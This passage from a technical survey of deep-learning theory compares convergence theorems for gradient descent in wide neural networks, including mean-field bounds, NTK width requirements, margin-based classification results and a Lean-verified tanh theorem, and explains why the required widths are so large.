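Here A and B bound the labels and the outputs, and M and Q bound the slope and curvature of a neuron's output as a function of its weights. For small steps, the factor is below 1 exactly when λ > λ_*. In that case, the output at a fixed input and time is within C√((1 + log(2/δ))/m) of the mean-field limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where C does not depend on the time. Covering a million time points simultaneously requires a union bound, which makes the error bound about 1.8 times larger at δ = 0.01.

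The theorem controls the error for all times, but its condition λ > λ_* is very restrictive, because under it width eventually stops being useful. Each update uses the same example and the same prediction error for every neuron in the network, so it multiplies the distance between any two neurons by at most |1 − γλ| + γ(A + B)Q, which is also below 1. All the neurons therefore converge to the same weights, and a network of any width ends up computing the function of a single neuron.

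*A constrained Wasserstein gradient flow for mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2026) has a similar trade-off for noisy training under a constraint. Its general bound grows exponentially with time, and becomes uniform in time only when the contraction in the dynamics is stronger than the interactions between neurons.

### A growth rate that fades with the loss

Without noise or a penalty, a bound for all times is still possible if the infinite network learns fast enough. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, use the fact that a neuron's velocity is an average of the prediction error times the gradient of its output. The rate at which a displacement can grow is therefore at most a constant C times the square root of the loss. Interactions alone cannot increase the root-mean-square displacement, so over all of training it grows by a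 factor of at most

exp(C ∫ √loss dt).

If the loss falls like (1 + t)⁻³, the integral of its square root over all time is 2, and the factor never exceeds e^(2C). If the loss falls like (1 + t)⁻², the factor is (1 + t)^C, and if it falls like (1 + t)⁻¹, the factor is nearly e^(2C√t).

New errors still accumulate at a steady rate, which gives a displacement of order t/√m, as in the middle row of the table. The weights may in fact drift without limit, but the output need not. Consider a single direction in which the displacement X follows

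dX/dt = −hX + √h · 0.01,

where h measures how strongly that direction affects the output. With h = 10⁻⁶, X eventually reaches 10, but the change in the output is √h X, which never exceeds 0.01. The errors in a mean-field comparison have this form because they arise from a difference in outputs, so a direction with little effect on the output also receives little error. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound the difference between the outputs and let the weights drift apart.

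Their induction bounds three quantities together: the root-mean-square displacement of the neurons, the largest displacement of any neuron and the difference in outputs. It holds until a time of order m^(1/6), when the second-order terms become too large. After that, the proof no longer tracks the neurons and instead uses the fact that gradient flow never increases the loss, so the finite and infinite networks both stay close to the target and hence to each other. If the loss of the infinite network falls like t^(−c) with c > 2, the squared difference between the outputs is of order m^(−min(1, c/6)) at all times. The same argument covers finite training sets and finite step sizes. In several synthetic problems with smooth targets, the loss did fall fast enough to meet the condition on c.

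The constants remain large. If the loss starts to fall only after a time B, the bound contains exp(20C(B + c/(c − 2))). With c = 3 and B = C = 1 this is e⁸⁰, and keeping the squared difference below 0.01 takes at least 10³⁸ d neurons. A delay of order log d keeps the required width polynomial in d. This covers single-index targets of information exponent 2 if the loss then falls quickly. With a delay of order d, as for exponent 4, the required width becomes exponential in d, and the 2025 theorem applies instead.

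### Theorems for a fixed number of steps

Many theorems fix the number of training steps before choosing the width, so they don't need to hold for unlimited training time. How restrictive this is depends on how fast the tracked quantities grow. The restriction is mild in the signal-noise proof of Kou and colleagues, where the coefficients grow only logarithmically.

The price is higher for Riedl, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. A physics-informed network learns to solve a differential equation by reducing the residual, the mismatch between the two sides of the equation. Riedl and colleagues train it with regularised Newton and Gauss–Newton steps, which solve a linear system at each update. They scale the output by m^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1. For any fixed number K of steps, the network then stays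 within

(C/δ)(m^(−(β − 1/2)) + m^(−(1 − β)))

of a deterministic limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The best choice, β = 3/4, gives an error of order m^(−1/4).

The theorem does not specify how the constant C depends on K. A separate condition requires m^ρ to exceed a multiple of K, where ρ is below 1/4 at β = 3/4. Doubling the number of steps K therefore multiplies the required width m by more than 16, even if C stays the same.

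Riedl and colleagues also prove that the residual of the limiting network goes to zero as training continues. The eigenvalues that set the speed of learning come arbitrarily close to zero, so they have no positive lower bound λ0. Each component of the residual still decays, but there is no common rate. Together the two theorems imply that a wide enough finite network reaches any given accuracy, because one can choose K so that the limiting network is accurate enough and then choose the width for that K. The theorems give no explicit width and do not show whether the finite network stays accurate after step K.

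Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, give explicit rates for residual networks built from two-layer blocks. Let ℓ be the number of blocks, m the number of hidden neurons in each and D the dimension of the vector passed from block to block. After a fixed number of gradient-descent steps, the difference from the infinitely large network is at most a constant times

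1/ℓ + √(D/(mℓ)) + 1/√D,

with a logarithm of 1/δ in the last term. A larger D improves the last term but worsens the middle one. For a budget of P parameters, the best compromise has D of order P^(1/3) and an error of order P^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as many parameters. Measurements on the vectors inside the network match this rate. The output converged faster, and Chaintron and colleagues conjecture a rate of P^(−1/5) for it.

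The constant in front grows faster than exponentially in the number of steps times the number of training examples. The experiment by Chaintron and colleagues had 15 steps and 10 examples, and even plain exponential growth in the product would give e¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁵. The measured errors fit the last two terms with coefficients of only 0.8 and 2.5. The theorem predicts well how the error falls with size, but its constant is almost no guide to how the error grows with training time. They expect that a more careful proof could reduce the constant considerably.

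## The widths the theorems require, in numbers

*Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (Li and Liang, 2018) contains one of the first theorems of this kind, in which the length of training determines the required width. The theorem covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on classes made up of well-separated clusters. The required width is polynomial in the number of classes and clusters, in 1/δ, where δ is the distance between classes, and in 1/ε, where ε is the target error on new data.

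Their proof sketch shows where 1/ε comes from. With the other quantities fixed and logarithms ignored, one step of size η lowers the loss by about ηmε² while the error exceeds ε, so training takes about 1/(ηmε²) steps. Each step moves a neuron by at most about η, and the weights start with standard deviation 1/√m, so too many neurons may have switched after about ε/(η√m) steps. Training finishes before then when m ≥ 1/ε⁶, so lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this width by a million. The bound on switching assumes full-size gradients at every step. Du and colleagues used the exponential decay of the loss instead, so their width, n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), does not depend on the target accuracy.

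### Squared loss: from n⁶ towards n

Song and Yang kept the induction argument of Du and colleagues and improved its estimates. Replacing Markov's inequality with Bernstein's lowers the required width to n⁴ log³(n/δ)/λ0⁴. Their other two improvements use more information about the inputs.

- The velocity of neuron r has length √(eᵀA_r e/m), where e is the error vector and A_r is the neuron's contribution to the kernel matrix. The original proof bounds this by √(n/m)‖e‖. Using the range α from the matrix Bernstein inequality in place of n gives a width of n³α/λ0⁴, up to logarithms.
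- If every inner product |x_i·x_j| is at most θ/√n, switching neurons change the kernel less. The width is then n²α(α + θ²)/λ0⁴, which is of order n² for orthogonal inputs.

Razborov restated several results under common assumptions, with inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere and λ0 of order one. The table gives the resulting widths for 10,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, omitting constants and logarithms. All the results are for ReLU networks in which only the first layer is trained.

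| Result | Width | At n = 10,000, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Song and Yang | n⁴/d² | 10¹⁰ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n⁴/d³ | 10⁷ |
| Razborov | the larger of n and n⁴/d⁴ | 10⁴ |
| Fewest neurons that could fit the labels | n/d | 10 |

*Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) proves convergence for smooth activations once the square root of the number of parameters exceeds the sample size. Here that requires a width of about 100,000 neurons, a hundredth of what their ReLU result requires but ten times Razborov's figure.

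Song and Yang listed as open problems whether a width m of order n suffices and whether a parameter count md of order n does. Razborov's theorem gives a width of order n, up to logarithms, for random inputs when d exceeds n^(3/4). The same width suffices in lower dimensions if the output weights learn faster than the hidden ones by a factor well above 1 + n/d, but the proof then relies on the output layer to fit the data. The second problem remains open even for random inputs, although Razborov's experiments suggest that gradient descent may converge almost down to the last row of the table.

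Width conditions that contain λ0 can grow faster with n than their explicit powers of n suggest, because in a fixed dimension λ0 goes to zero as the sample grows. In three dimensions, the bounds of Karhadkar and colleagues put λ0 between about 1/n² and 1/n, so the factor 1/λ0⁴ alone is between about n⁴ and n⁸.

### Classification with a margin

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, replaced the condition on λ0 with one that involves the labels. They train the same ReLU network with logistic loss. Their assumption is that some function v, which gives every weight vector w a vector v(w) of length at most 1, satisfies

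y_i E[v(w)·x_i 1{w·x_i > 0}] ≥ γ

for every example, with w a standard Gaussian vector. In other words, a small shift of each neuron along its own direction a_r v(w_r) raises the margins of all the examples together. The number γ is at most 1/2. It is positive for some v whenever no two inputs are parallel, and it is large when the labels follow a pattern that the kernel can pick up.

Two features of the proof remove the powers of n and 1/ε. First, logistic loss has a derivative no larger than the loss, and comparing the weights with a fixed reference point bounds the sum of these derivatives over training by a multiple of log(1/ε)/γ², up to a term in log(n/δ). The movement of a neuron therefore does not grow with the number of steps. Second, the kernel has to preserve only one good direction instead of all n eigenvalues. A neuron may move up to γ²/16, whereas the squared-loss proof with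 Bernstein's inequality allows only λ0/(12n). A union bound over the n examples then adds a logarithm.

The explicit condition, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, is

m ≥ 65,536 (√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε))² / γ⁸,

where ε now denotes the average training loss. For n = 1,000 and δ = ε = 0.01 it requires 8.0×10⁶/γ⁸ neurons. Raising n to a million adds only 23 per cent. But even at the largest possible margin, γ = 1/2, the condition requires two billion neurons.

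For random labels, the required width again grows as a power of n. Ji and Telgarsky show that, with probability 0.9, γ is at most 1/√(20n), so 1/γ⁸ is at least 160,000 n⁴. At n = 1,000, the required width exceeds 10²⁴.

Ji and Telgarsky also compute a margin of at least 1/(60d) for noisy XOR data, in which the label depends on which of the first two coordinates is non-zero and the other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. At d = 6 the width formula gives about 2×10²⁷ neurons. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* reports experiments on the same data with 128 neurons, where the test error was about 0.15d²/n. Some dependence on γ is unavoidable in a lazy-training proof, because Ji and Telgarsky show that with √(d − 2)/4 neurons or fewer, there is a probability of 1/2 that the initial kernel features fail to separate four such points. That lower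 limit grows like 1/√γ, which is far below 1/γ⁸.

For deep ReLU networks, *Optimal Rates* requires a width of L¹⁶/γ⁸ to bound the training error, down from L²² in earlier work. Its theorem on test error multiplies the width by n³d, which is 10¹¹ for 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. For networks with one hidden layer, *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains a test error of order 1/(γ²n) with a width polylogarithmic in n.

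A polylogarithmic width can still be very large. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) requires a width that grows like (log n/γ)^(6L+4) for deep networks with smooth activations. With two hidden layers (L = 2) and n = 1,000, the factor (log n)¹⁶ is about 2.7×10¹³, which is more than n⁴.

Theorems about test error in regression can avoid depending on λ0 by stopping training early. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, after T steps of size η, the squared difference between a deep network of width m and kernel regression is at most of order d(ηT)⁴/m, with a constant exponential in depth. Doubling the training time therefore requires 16 times the width to keep the same bound. If the target function is known only to lie in the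 kernel's function space, about √n steps suffice and the required width is of order d n^(5/2).

The table leaves out constants and logarithms in n and δ.

| Source | Loss | Hidden layers | Data assumption | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liang | Cross-entropy | 1, ReLU | Well-separated clusters | Polynomial in 1/ε and the cluster parameters |
| Du and colleagues | Squared | 1, ReLU | λ0 > 0 | n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) |
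| Song and Yang | Squared | 1, ReLU | λ0 > 0 | n⁴/λ0⁴ |
| Razborov | Squared | 1, ReLU | Uniform on the sphere | max(n, n⁴/d⁴) |
| Zou and colleagues | Several | L, ReLU | Separation φ | n²⁶L³⁸/φ⁸ |
| Ji and Telgarsky | Logistic | 1, ReLU | Kernel margin γ | log²(1/ε)/γ⁸ |
| *Optimal Rates* | Logistic | L, ReLU | Kernel margin γ | L¹⁶/γ⁸ (training error) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Squared | L, smooth | Target in the kernel's space | d n^(5/2) (test error) |
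| Zhu | Squared | 1, tanh | λ0 > 0 | n⁴/λ0⁴ |

### A machine-checked theorem

The last row of the table comes from a theorem by Zhu, and Lean's kernel has checked its whole proof. An AI-assisted workflow under human supervision produced the Lean code.

The network has one hidden layer of tanh neurons, output scaling 1/√m and squared loss. Gradient flow trains the hidden and output weights, while the biases stay at their starting values. Neurons start in the pairs with opposite output signs described earlier, so the initial predictions are all zero. If λ0 > 0 and the width meets two explicit conditions, there is a set of starting weights, with probability at least 1 − δ, on which the following holds for every time horizon T:

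- a gradient-flow path from the starting weights up to time T exists;
- it is the only such path;
- along it, ‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ0 t/2) ‖y‖².

The rate is half that of Du and colleagues because Zhu lets the smallest eigenvalue fall to λ0/4 instead of λ0/2. The same set of starting weights works for every T, so the guarantee holds however long training runs.

The only substantial assumption about the data is λ0 > 0, which the Lean code does not prove for any particular distribution of weights. The general theorem covers any bounded activation whose derivative is bounded and does not jump or change too fast. The Lean code verifies these properties for tanh, but ReLU does not satisfy all of them.

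Writing the argument in Lean meant supplying several steps that informal proofs pass over.

Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, so the good event must be measurable. Zhu's good event contains the starting weights for which the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at least λ0/2. This eigenvalue varies continuously with the weights, so the set is closed and therefore measurable.

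*Existence and uniqueness.* Zhu constructs the flow by the modification outside a ball described earlier, and proves uniqueness with Grönwall's inequality.

Informal proofs often deal with the circularity between small movement and fast decay just by mentioning continuity. Zhu wrote out the first-exit argument in full.

He also had to prove the matrix Bernstein inequality, starting from a theorem of Lieb on matrix functions, because the version of Lean's mathematical library he used did not include the inequality.

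### Why the width is so large

Zhu evaluated the conditions for δ = 0.01 and labels of typical size 1, using ten random datasets of each kind. The lower figure in each range uses the median λ0, and the upper figure uses the smallest.

| Condition | 16 inputs, 8 dimensions | 32 inputs, 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel close to its mean at the start | 1.8–2.7×10⁸ | 3.9–9.0×10⁸ |
| Kernel stable during training | 2.5–5.4×10¹⁵ | 1.0–5.5×10¹⁶ |

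The second condition determines the total, so the sharper variance proxy would not reduce it, because it affects only the first. The smallest of these networks, for a dataset of 16 points, would need about 90 petabytes to store its weights at four bytes each.

With inputs of length 1, the second condition works out to m > 672² n⁴/λ0⁴. It comes from three inequalities:

1. No neuron moves farther than R = 12n/(λ0√m).
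2. No entry of the kernel matrix then changes by more than 14R.
3. The norm of the change is then at most 14nR, which must be below λ0/4.

Each inequality covers a worst case, and the worst cases cannot all occur together. The first allows for all the examples moving a neuron in the same direction. The second allows for every neuron moving by the full amount R in the worst direction, even though an entry is an average over neurons whose changes partly cancel. It also allows for tanh and its slope both equalling 1 at the same point, which is impossible because the slope is 1 − tanh². The third allows for all n² entries changing by the maximum amount with the same sign.

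R shrinks only like 1/√m, so the required width grows with the square of every overestimate. For 16 inputs and the smallest λ0, about 0.048, the constant contributes a factor of 450,000, n⁴ a factor of 66,000 and 1/λ0⁴ a factor of about 180,000. The required width in the earlier ReLU example with n = 100 reached 5×10²¹ for similar reasons, and Markov's inequality increased it further.

The condition is sufficient, so narrower networks may still converge. Razborov's run with 5,000 inputs and 100 neurons did, for instance. In the networks the theorem describes, each neuron's weight vector starts with length about 3 and moves no farther than about 0.00005. Zhu says the theorem has narrow practical reach and presents it as a check on the theory and as reusable verified components.

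### The lazy-training objection

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, who introduced the term "lazy training", pointed out that the regime comes from how the output is scaled, not from width itself. Multiplying a model's output by a large constant lets a tiny movement of the weights fit the labels, so the model stays close to its linear approximation. The factor 1/√m has this effect as the width m grows, but the mean-field factor 1/m does not.

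Critics object that theorems about this regime are irrelevant to practice, because a network whose neurons barely move learns no useful features and only reweights the random ones it started with. In 2022, Razborov granted that the criticism has some basis, but replied that, at least for regression, the evidence for convergence outside the regime was fragmentary or purely empirical, and that mathematicians usually approach a hard problem through simple cases.

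This reply is sound if the question is whether gradient descent can reach zero training error on a non-convex loss. The theorems settle that question for any labels, which classical optimisation theory could not do. They do not show that networks of ordinary width succeed for the same reason. Razborov's experiments, in which up to 42 per cent of the neuron-input pairs switched, suggest that the reason can be different.

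The objection is stronger for prediction on new data. On noisy XOR data, any classifier based on the kernel needs on the order of d² examples, and Ji and Telgarsky's margin implies that this many suffice, up to logarithms. Taheri and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent with a very large step size, η = m, needs only on the order of d examples, also up to logarithms. In 1,000 dimensions, that is roughly a thousand examples instead of a million. Their network has constant width and reaches perfect test accuracy after about log d steps. However, its activation, z², suits the problem unusually well, because the XOR label is a difference of two squares and two such neurons can represent it exactly.

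### Convergence outside the lazy regime

A mean-field theorem from 2018 does not require the weights to stay close to their initial values. It shows that if the initial neurons densely cover the parameter space and gradient flow converges, the limit is a global minimum. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) extends this from ReLU and bounded activations to GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, and to a single attention layer. The result applies to very wide models and still assumes convergence.

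Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, covers gradient descent with finite steps on a broad family that includes multi-layer transformers. For almost every starting point, the weights reach the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes. There are three main assumptions:

- Every block of the network is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near each point. This admits tanh, GELU, softmax and layer normalisation, and excludes ReLU.
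- Polynomials in the sizes of the weights bound each block and its rate of change.
- Near a stationary point w*, a gradient step does not carry the weights away from w* too fast. Formally, ∇L(w)·(w − w*) ≥ −ρ‖∇L(w)‖² for some constant ρ, except where the gradient is already tiny.

Instead of λ0, Wang uses a lower bound on the gradient whose constant depends on the current weights and is positive except on a set of measure zero. The argument does not show how large the constant is. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside this set is a global minimum. Bad local minima could still exist inside the set, since a single point has measure zero, and such a point can attract a whole region of starting points.

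Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, give explicit widths. They train deep networks by gradient flow with added Gaussian noise and a ridge penalty, at noise level 1/β. They match the penalty to the initial weights so that noise and penalty alone would leave the initial Gaussian distribution unchanged, and only the loss pulls the weights away from it. For any event B and any α > 1, the probabilities at time t and at the start then satisfy

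P_t(B) ≤ (E₀[e^(2(α−1)βL)])^(1/(2α)) · P_0(B)^((α−1)/α),

where L is the loss and E₀ the average over the initial weights.

This inequality replaces the induction. It extends a Gaussian tail bound at the start to every later time, however far the weights have moved, but the initial failure probability must be much smaller. Here the bad event B is that the kernel matrix has a small eigenvalue. The first factor stays moderate only if α − 1 is about 1/β, and the exponent of P_0(B) is then also about 1/β. With β = 1,000, guaranteeing that B has probability at most 0.01 later requires an initial probability of order e^(−4,600). The initial probability falls exponentially with the width, so m must be at least of order βn/λ1, up to logarithms, where λ1 is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like H∞, built from the outputs of the first hidden layer.

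Since β must be at least of order n/λ1, the width is at least of order n²/λ1². The expected loss then decays exponentially to a floor that depends on the noise. With several hidden layers and standard scaling, the floor contains a term of order n²/(λ1²β). Making this term small requires β well above n²/λ1², which raises the width to order n³/λ1³. The proof assumes twice-differentiable activations, bounded in the last hidden layer, and a depth that does not grow with n. The noise has equal strength in every direction, unlike the noise of stochastic gradient descent. In experiments by Tsipory and colleagues, the network's gradients moved away from their initial values, so training was not lazy. For one hidden layer, they also prove that the loss goes to zero if the noise is eventually switched off.
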